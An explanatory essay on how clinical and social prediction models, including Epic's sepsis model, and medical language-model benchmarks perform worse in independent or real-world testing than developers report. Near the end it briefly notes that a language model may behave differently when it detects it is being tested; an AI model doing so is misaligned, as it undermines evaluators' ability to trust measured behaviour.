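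Epic disputed the result. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's objection that the threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team but not attending physicians and nurses. Epic also said the study had skipped the tuning hospitals need to do before deployment.

These objections apply to the alerts but not to the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version's predictor weights as fixed. If they were, tuning that version could not have improved its ranking of patients either.

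Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These were the sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. They accounted for 7% of the sepsis cases and one in 38 stays with an alert.

According to MedCity News (2021), Epic also pointed to a more favourable study from Colorado. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) tested the model on 8,206 stays at five hospitals and identified sepsis by diagnosis code. One of the researchers worked for Epic. The model's AUC was 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score but below Epic's range. The true AUC may be a little higher, because the 0.73 probably describes a single threshold. The reported sensitivity and positive predictive value imply a specificity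 of about 0.82, and the average of sensitivity and specificity is 0.74, close to the reported AUC.

Dutta and colleagues cite another study of the first version, by Cull and colleagues, that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. Both results are well above Michigan's 0.63, as one would expect if the outcome definition explained part of the gap. But they come from other hospitals, so differences between patients may also explain some of it.

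### Scores given after doctors had acted

A sepsis score can be accurate and still useless if it rises only after a doctor has recognised the disease. The first version included antibiotics among its predictors, so a doctor's order could raise the score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took the highest score from each stay up to a cutoff and changed only the cutoff.

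| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before both the criteria and the first treatment or test order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row shows how researchers usually count scores. Even that method gives the model credit for cases that doctors already suspected, a problem Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a treatment or test before the patient met the criteria. Bennett and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in Colorado, where the model reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

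The AUC of 0.47 probably understates the model's performance. An earlier cut-off leaves less data for a prediction. Patients without sepsis also had more chances to receive a high score, because they stayed for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission. Still, the result is weak evidence that the first version could warn doctors of anything they did not already suspect.

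Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 falls between the first two rows, so at Michigan the choice of which scores to count could change the AUC by more than the whole gap. This doesn't prove that Epic counted late scores. If Epic dated onset to the first intervention and dropped every later score, its timing rule was stricter than the usual one. Only customers can open the documentation with the details, and outside descriptions conflict. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, write that Epic originally classified cases by lactate values, whereas Singh says it used billing codes.

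### The same model at nine hospitals

In 2023, Lyons and colleagues tested the first version on more than 800,000 stays at nine hospitals in one network. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals, according to figures Lyons's team supplied for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Because one team did all the testing, the spread must come mainly from differences in patients, care or record-keeping. Each hospital had at least 33,000 stays, so chance can explain very little of it.

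The two hospitals with the lowest AUCs had the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of stays, compared with 4% and 5% at the two hospitals with the highest AUCs. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Such patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood tests with or without sepsis, which makes sepsis harder to detect. This narrower case mix would lower the AUC of almost any sepsis model.

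All nine hospitals had results below Epic's lowest figure. Differences between hospitals could explain this if outcomes for patients at Epic's three development sites were unusually easy to predict, but a difference in outcome definition or timing is at least as likely an explanation.

### Epic's other prediction tools

If Epic routinely inflated its figures, all of its tools should do worse in independent tests than Epic reports. Patel and colleagues checked this by combining 22 external validations and comparing the results with Epic's documentation.

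| Tool | AUC reported by Epic | Independent AUC | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, performed almost exactly as Epic reported. Patel and colleagues conclude that the tools for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care performed below the range Epic reported. The tool for missed appointments had a gap of 0.15, but Epic gave no range for it.

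The shortfall for readmission is doubtful. The pooled AUC has a confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.73, which touches Epic's interval of 0.73 to 0.74. The pool includes a Swiss hospital, a group of cancer patients, and 467 patients receiving antibiotics by infusion outside the hospital, for whom the AUC was only 0.51. The four results for general inpatients at American hospitals range from 0.71 to 0.76, so Epic's 0.73 was about right for those patients.

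For end-of-life care, two of the three studies covered only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, so some of the gap remains in a broad population. The pooled sepsis figure may be slightly too low because two of its three studies used Michigan patients from overlapping periods, and it excludes both studies that relied on diagnosis codes.

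### Version 2 of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic developed it using the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts a patient as a case if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

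Independent results for the updated model agreed with Epic's. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) cite an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's three validation sites, though Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88. Wong's team measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 after local tuning, over 227,091 visits at four health systems. Andrew Wong was also first author of the unfavourable 2021 study, so it is hard to dismiss that earlier result as hostility to the vendor.

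| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per visit | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same visits, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, but comparing the new results with the AUC of 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement because the two studies covered different patients. The 2021 study covered hospital admissions, while the new one also included people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to recognise as non-cases.

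Most alerts were still false, mainly because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, it occurred in only 18 of every 1,000 visits. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own validation gave a positive predictive value of 14–20% at the same sensitivity, so the developer's figures were realistic in this respect too. A hospital that looked only at the AUC could still have been surprised by the number of false alerts.

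The last row of the table shows how a developer's advice can affect an independent test. Epic advised against using scores from the first hour of care until a complete blood count was available, because those scores were unreliable. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting them as missed cases would lower the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging the scores, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a warning would need to count them.

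Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' actions. When Wong and colleagues stopped counting scores at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. But their AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores before the first lactate order, which fits poorly with that conclusion.

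### Definitions of sepsis and the choice of patients

Dutta and colleagues directly measured the effect of the outcome definition. They retrained version 2 on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, using the Sepsis-3 definition. They then ran it silently on 198,494 later visits and scored the same predictions under three definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
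|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in every row, so the 0.09 difference in AUC comes entirely from how the researchers identified cases and dated their onset. That is about half to two thirds of the original gap between Epic and Michigan. A developer could report an AUC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same model by choosing among three respectable definitions. The definition used in training did not give the highest AUC, so a developer could not assume that its own definition would.

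The choice of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Both figures are correct, but the higher one measures how well the model screens everyone who arrives, while the lower one is more relevant to doctors on the wards.

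### One score per patient or one per prediction

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers must decide what to count as one prediction. Suppose a hospital scores a patient once an hour, and she develops sepsis at hour 20. Her score passes the alert threshold at hours 3, 4, 5 and 18. A per-patient analysis counts one correct warning. A per-prediction analysis might count an alert as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours, which makes the alert at hour 18 correct and the other three false. The positive predictive value for this patient is 100% by the first method and 25% by the second.

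The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to version 2, without local tuning, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from six to 24.

They argue that the analysis per patient favours the model. For a patient with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay for these patients was under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. At Michigan, patients without sepsis had long stays, so the same kind of comparison probably worked against the model. The direction of the bias therefore depends on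 which patients are in the sample. The bias may also explain part of the variation in AUC between the four health systems that tested version 2, since the AUC was highest where patients had the fewest scores.

Studies that calculate an AUC per prediction can also do so in different ways. For version 2, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predicting sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for eight hours, both far above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found. Local tuning may have raised the higher figures, but the method probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. Pooling all hours raises the AUC of a model that scores patients higher soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

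The time window used to judge whether an alert is correct has a similar effect. Ostermayer and colleagues studied the first version in two emergency departments in Houston, where it raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within six hours, the positive predictive value is 7.6%. If it counts whenever the patient has sepsis at any point in the visit, the value is 31.4%. The second figure also includes as correct the alerts that came after sepsis had begun, which were half the alerts in patients with sepsis.

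The right unit of analysis depends on how a hospital will use the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, an analysis per patient is close to what staff will experience. If each high score interrupts a nurse, an analysis per prediction is closer. Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

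### Seven systems for diabetic eye disease

Several companies sell software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The software uses photographs of the eye to determine whether a patient needs to see a specialist. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (2021), Lee and colleagues ran seven such systems from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans who had attended screening in Seattle or Atlanta.

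Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% across the seven systems, and one system missed about a quarter of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. All seven analysed the same images, so differences in outcome definition, unit of analysis or patients cannot explain the range. The systems differed in how well they handled these patients and cameras.

Lee and colleagues included every image regardless of quality. A developer who tests only on clear photographs would get a higher score, which would be correct for such photographs. The study did not reveal which result belonged to which company, so readers could not compare each system's result with its maker's claims. It tested only systems whose companies agreed to take part, and companies that expected a poor result had a reason to decline.

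### Which causes imply fault by the developer?

None of the sepsis studies scored the first version of the model under both Epic's and Michigan's definitions on the same patients, so no one can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the original gap. Several causes could each explain much of it, but some reflect much worse on the developer than others.

A developer can reasonably use a different definition of sepsis if it states the definition clearly, because there is no agreed test for the condition. But the definition must suit the product's purpose. Billing codes may be adequate for counting cases across a health system, but they are a poor target for a tool meant to warn doctors about patients they might miss. Epic's choice of billing codes therefore deserves criticism, even if its calculation was correct. Epic addressed the problem in version 2 by switching to clinical criteria.

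Independent researchers also score once per patient, so the practice isn't a fault in itself. It becomes misleading when a vendor reports only the per-patient figure for a tool that sends repeated alerts.

Poor timing is harder to excuse, because an early-warning tool has to be right before staff act. A developer who includes antibiotics among the predictors should expect them to reveal what the doctor already thinks. Including them is a design fault whether or not it raised the published AUC. A hospital's own retrospective test can easily repeat the mistake, as Kamran and colleagues' AUC of 0.87 shows.

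A developer is at fault for its choice of test sites only if it presents the result as a forecast for other hospitals. Epic's figures for version 2 are internal validation because they came from the three health systems that had supplied the training data. Tuttle and colleagues reported an encouraging AUC of 0.86 at hospitals outside that group, but those hospitals all belong to a single health system.

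These studies neither establish nor rule out selective reporting by developers, which would be a serious fault. The accurate figures for the deterioration index and version 2 are evidence against a general habit of exaggeration. Independent evidence can be selective too. Patel and colleagues suspect that unfavourable validations are less likely to be published, though editors may also find the failure of a widely used product more interesting than its success. Independence alone may matter less than readers assume, since Siontis and colleagues found almost the same median loss whether or not developers took part.

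Real distribution shift is not in itself a developer's fault, but failing to test for it can be. The hospitals in Lyons and colleagues' study had different patients, which no developer could have changed. However, the AUC of Epic's first version varied by 0.18 across hospitals in one network, and testing at a few varied hospitals before release would probably have revealed much of that variation.

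## Does the lesson carry over to other predictive tools and to general-purpose AI?

Tools that predict violence or school dropout work much like clinical prediction models, and their scores have fallen short in similar ways. Language models have also done far worse in realistic medical tests than on exam questions, but partly for different reasons. In a randomized study, three language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35% of the same cases. Much of the gap arose in the conversation between person and model, a step that sepsis scores don't involve.

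### Violence-risk tools

Prisons and psychiatric hospitals use violence-risk tools to help decide whom to detain or release. Some tools add up weighted risk factors, while others give clinicians a fixed list of factors to consider before making a judgement. Both kinds put people into risk categories, and researchers can later check who offended, so they can test these tools the same way they test clinical models.

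Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) asked in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* whether the tools perform better when their designers take part in the study. They collected results for the nine most common tools from 83 studies, with 104 samples and 30,165 people. About 31% of these people offended during an average follow-up of four and a half years. Designers co-wrote the studies behind 12 of the 104 samples.

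Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that a tool rates an offender at moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for a non-offender:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

A tool that predicts no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in the independent ones (2.45 to 3.88). If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both are 71% in the designers' studies and 64% in the independent ones, which gives AUCs of 0.71 and 0.64 for a yes-or-no test. On that assumption, the margin over chance was about a third smaller in the independent studies. Siontis and colleagues found almost no such difference in medicine.

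The comparison is partly unfair because the two groups of studies tested different tools. Of the 92 independent samples, 21 came from studies of the Psychopathy Checklist, which was designed to measure personality, not to predict offending. None of the designers' samples did. The result also depends on the threshold. When Singh and colleagues counted people at moderate risk as low risk, the estimated effect of authorship fell by more than half, and chance could easily explain what remained (p = 0.31). Adjusting for the type of offence and for the age and ethnicity of the samples left the estimate no smaller but less certain (p = 0.08).

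Even a real gap between designers' results and other researchers' results would not prove bias. Singh and colleagues suggest that designers may train the people who apply the tool more carefully, or may test it on people who resemble the development sample. They may also leave poor results unpublished. Earlier reviews disagreed about whether the gap exists. Blair and colleagues found it for three tools, but a review by researchers who had helped design two of those tools found similar AUCs whoever ran the study.

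### Wisconsin's school-dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year, the system estimated pupils' chances of finishing high school on time from more than 40 features of the pupils and their schools, such as test scores and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils.

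The AUC was 0.80, compared with Knowles's earlier estimate of 0.86. The system lost about 17% of its margin over chance, somewhat more than the median loss of 11% for cardiovascular models. One possible cause is that the department could train a model only on data from pupils old enough to have graduated or dropped out. The model for the 2020–21 school year was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Annual retraining could not remove this gap of at least five years, though Perdomo and colleagues do not estimate its effect on the AUC.

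As in medicine, calibration was worse than ranking. The system did sort pupils by risk, since 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. But it consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, the predicted chance was around 35% for white pupils and 60% for non-white pupils. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils who faced the same risk.

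Successful help can also make a prediction look wrong. If a pupil with a low score receives tutoring and then graduates, the score will look too pessimistic in the record. But this can't explain errors as large as Wisconsin's. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike except for the high-risk label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and the errors were several times larger than that.

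The interval includes zero, so the estimate does not show that the system helped anyone, despite its respectable AUC on real pupils. Part of the problem may have been how schools used the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on them and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Better predictions might not have changed much either. Perdomo and colleagues found that help could be targeted about as well with only school and district information as with individual scores, partly because five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

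### Exam questions and hospital records

A large language model learns to produce text from a vast collection of existing text, and people can use the same model to summarize a contract or suggest a diagnosis. Developers often demonstrate its medical ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, takes its questions from US medical licensing exams. A model's MedQA score estimates how well it would answer further exam questions, much as a held-out score estimates performance on further patients from the same hospital.

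In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether that estimate extends to real patients. For each exam question, they took the drug or diagnosis in the correct answer and searched a large medical centre's records for ten cases in which a doctor had written it into the assessment and plan. They compared the models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the matched cases.

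| Model | Exam questions | Patient records | Records, if exam answer was right | Records, if exam answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

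The last column does not appear in the paper but follows from the other three. If a model answers a share p of the exam questions correctly, then

accuracy on the records = p · α + (1 − p) · β,

where α is its accuracy on cases matched to questions it got right and β its accuracy on the others. Because the published figures are rounded, β could be off by a few percentage points.

Every model did worse on the records than on the exam. Alaa and colleagues also note that α was only slightly higher than each model's overall accuracy on the records, and conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct real-world decision. For some models, the exam looks more informative when α is compared with β. PMY MedLlama was right in 45% of cases after a correct exam answer and in only about 9% after a wrong one, so its exam answers helped show which topics it could handle, while GPT-4's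 exam answers were almost no help in predicting this.

The exam was even less useful for choosing between models. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero, although seven models are too few to measure it well. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks should be used only to find promising candidates, and that the decision to deploy them should then be based on prospective studies. If the results on these records are typical, MedQA may be unreliable even for finding promising candidates.

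The two tests differed in several ways. The hospital notes mentioned more medical concepts than the exam questions, including many details irrelevant to the decision. This change in inputs resembles distribution shift. The exam also listed possible answers, which the records did not. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 62.5% on average with the options and 50% without them, even though neither its knowledge nor the patients have changed.

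The standard for a correct answer also changed, from the official exam answer to a drug or diagnosis that the doctor had written in the record. A doctor's plan may contain several reasonable steps, and another doctor might have chosen differently. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, so its fall from 71% to 28% may partly reflect caution or a technical problem rather than wrong medical judgement. These differences resemble a changed outcome definition, and it's unclear from the study how much each one contributed to the fall.

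*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Bang, 2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, found a similar pattern. Leading models scored 84–90% on tests of exam knowledge and 45–69% on tests meant to resemble clinical practice. Bang calls exam scores misleading proxies for clinical readiness. But the gap does not measure a loss in performance the way external validation does, because the tests and their scoring rules differed and the practice tests may have been harder. In a more direct comparison that Bang cites, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when models had to carry on a dialogue with a patient.

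### When members of the public use a language model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with potential users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

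Bean and colleagues also gave each full scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants who used a model did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Because Bean and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the control group's higher odds.

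The conversations failed in two ways. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants left important information out of their first message, and they added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made good advice hard to recognize. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final answers were barely more precise, at 38.7%, so participants were not good at picking out the correct suggestions. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

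Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from this study to divide the loss into steps by starting with the test of the models alone and changing one condition at a time.

| Test | Accuracy | Loss in points | Closest problem in clinical validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives the doctors' full scenario | 95% | – | – |
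| It receives a participant's description instead | 83% | 12 | Distribution shift |
| It holds a conversation with the participant | 64% | 19 | Distribution shift, partly caused by the model |
| The participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 | Changed definition of success |

The last column is an interpretation, not part of Raman and colleagues' analysis. They group the first two losses together because a benchmark could include patients' own descriptions and longer conversations. They argue that measuring the last loss requires an experiment with people, since no set of questions can measure whether someone will follow the advice. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes. All the figures come from one study, so another system could show a very different split.

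The first two losses resemble distribution shift because the scenarios stayed the same while the information the model received changed. A clinical model has a similar problem when a new hospital doesn't record one of its predictors. In a conversation, though, the model can affect its own input by asking a good follow-up question that brings out a missing symptom. The last loss comes from scoring the person's answer instead of the model's. A company could correctly report that its model named a relevant condition in 64% of conversations, while a health service that scored its patients' answers found 34%.

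Existing tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the conditions in their scenarios and found little correlation between the models' scores on these questions and the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants who used it scored below 20%. Tests in which a second language model played the patient were little better as predictors. Their results were better and less varied than the real participants' results, and correlated only weakly with them.

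The participants acted out written scenarios and were not ill. A person with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too worried to describe them well. We therefore can't predict accuracy with real patients from this study, but it does show that a model can perform well alone without helping the people who use it.

Professionals can run into the same problem. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers thought their notes were better when a language model had helped, but the model did not improve their decisions about which patients needed a test. The workers' opinions of the notes were a poor measure of the quality of care.

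### Which questions do the benchmarks contain?

A health benchmark also has a case mix, of questions instead of patients. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks. The table compares some of their results with the main reasons people visit doctors' offices in the United States.

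| | Benchmark questions | Office visits |
|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 24% | 24% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |

A model's overall accuracy is Σ q_k · a_k, where a_k is its accuracy on questions of type k and q_k is the share of questions of that type. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions about chronic disease and 90% of all others. It scores 88% if 5.5% of the questions are about chronic disease, as in the benchmark, but 78% if the share is 39%, as in office visits, even though its accuracy on each type of question is the same.

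This example assumes that the model is worse on chronic disease, which Rajkomar and colleagues do not claim. They say the benchmarks contain too little evidence to know. The gap in evidence is widest for mental health emergencies. Only 73 questions involved suicidal thoughts, and nine of those came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes simulated conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot that mishandled 28% of such conversations would still have about a 5% chance of passing all nine. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a tutorial on healthcare benchmarks, warns that high scores give a false sense of readiness, and these small samples support that warning for rare but dangerous situations.

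However, office visits are an imperfect comparison, because people may ask a chatbot about a new rash but leave managing their diabetes to their doctor. Rajkomar and colleagues also report that fewer than 11% of the questions concerned children or older adults, but they could judge age only from what each question mentioned, so a 70-year-old who did not state her age would probably count as an ordinary adult. The benchmarks clearly differ from medical practice, but measuring how far they differ from actual use would require a representative sample of what people ask chatbots.

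### The case for transfer to general-purpose models

The reasoning about held-out test sets applies equally to non-medical data, such as exam questions and programming tasks. Users may bring tasks unlike those in the benchmark. A model with broad training may handle these tasks better, but its benchmark score still estimates only how well it performs on tasks like the benchmark's.

Developers of general-purpose models face the same incentives. A company that sells a model benefits from a high score, and it can often choose which tests to report, how to instruct the model and how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model solves each problem on half of its attempts, with independent results. It scores 50% with one attempt per problem, but 94% if it gets four attempts and only one has to succeed. Both figures are correct, but the second is useful only to someone who can tell which of the four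 answers are correct. The scoring method also affected results for the version 2 sepsis model, whose AUC was much higher when researchers scored each patient once than when they scored every prediction.

The medical studies also provide direct evidence about general-purpose AI, because they tested GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models' broad training did not prevent large gaps between their results in testing and in use. How far those findings extend to other tasks depends partly on how closely a test can imitate the job. Raman and colleagues contrast medicine with programming, where evaluators can run a model's code in an isolated environment to see whether it works. They expect finance and law to resemble medicine, because decisions there affect real people or markets. Even in programming, a user who omits half the requirements would cause the same kind of loss as a patient who omits symptoms.

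### The case against transfer

The worst failures on X-rays occurred because incidental features of one or two institutions' data, such as scanner type, were correlated with the disease. A general-purpose model learns from a very large number of sources, not from a single hospital, so it is less likely to depend on features peculiar to any one of them. This is a good reason to expect its performance to drop less from one hospital to another than researchers saw with the WILDS tissue images.

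A benchmark can be narrow even when the model's training data is broad. Exam questions are a narrow sample because their writers supply all the necessary facts and leave out most distractions. Broad training also makes leakage harder to rule out. A model trained on much of the public internet may already have seen published test questions and their answers, so its developers have more trouble ruling out leakage than a hospital that keeps its test patients separate.

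Many uses of general-purpose AI also have no fixed outcome, such as whether a patient develops kidney failure. A question about back pain, for example, has many acceptable answers. AUC requires a yes-or-no outcome, and calibration requires predicted probabilities, so the finding that calibration suffers more than ranking has no direct counterpart for a chatbot that gives advice without stating a probability. Open-ended answers leave more room for disagreement about scoring. One model's AUC varied by 0.09 across three established definitions of sepsis, and evaluators of free text have many more definitions of success to choose from.

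New models also appear faster than researchers can test them. Siontis and colleagues found that most new clinical models go without an independent validation for at least five years, by which time a language model may be long out of use. Bean and colleagues published their results for GPT-4o in February 2026. Two months later, Rajkomar and colleagues were using GPT-5.2 to sort their questions. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions and its performance might drop less in conversation, so the old percentages shouldn't be applied to it. Favourable results shouldn't be assumed to carry over either. D'Amour and colleagues found that models built from the same code and data could behave differently under new conditions, and successive versions of a language model usually differ far more than those models did.

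Users also change. People may learn which details a model needs, and some of Bean's participants steered a conversation away from the model's mistakes. A study that gives each person at most two scenarios would miss any improvement with practice. People who come to trust a model may also give it harder tasks or check its answers less carefully, which would lower performance. A fixed set of questions can't show which effect is larger. Unlike an ordinary risk score, a language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

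### Which parts of the lesson survive?

The statistical part of the lesson carries over fully. A score measures performance on the kinds of cases in the test, and anyone who applies it to other kinds has to justify doing so. This is harder to justify for general-purpose models, because developers can't list all the tasks people will use them for.

The lesson about definitions is more important for general-purpose AI. Two teams testing a sepsis model might disagree about who had sepsis, while teams testing a medical chatbot might also disagree about whether to score its first answer, the whole conversation or the patient's decision. A reader who sees only the model's name and a percentage can't tell which of these was scored.

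The size of the clinical losses does not carry over. The typical loss of 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC was measured in models that made the same kind of prediction at both hospitals. It can't be converted into an expected loss for a model that moves from exam questions to conversations, and the few medical studies of that change found gaps of six to about 60 percentage points. The estimate that a narrower case mix explains half or more of the lost AUC also applies only to the models and trials it came from.

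The warning about local shortcuts applies least to a broadly trained model that a hospital uses as supplied. It applies more if the hospital trains the model further on its own records, because the model could then learn to rely on that hospital's scanners, templates and coding habits. Testing that version at another site would be a sensible check.

For most other uses, testing at a second site would miss the larger problem. Bean's participants all lived in one country and worked on the same ten scenarios, yet they did far worse than the models alone. The closest equivalent of external validation for a chatbot is a test with the people who will use it, on the problems they bring to it, scored by what they do afterwards.

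## Is external validation itself the right test?

External validation is the right way to find out whether a model works beyond the data its developers used, but one good result is weak grounds for using it at another hospital or five years later. Clinical researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about what to do. Some want more external validations, some want tests only at hospitals that plan to use the model, and some want repeated local tests instead of external validation.

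### The argument that no model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues object to calling any model "validated". Patients differ between hospitals, clinicians measure things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time. A model's performance will therefore vary, and a single external validation is only a snapshot of it. Even good results at tens of varied locations would not guarantee that the model works at the next one.

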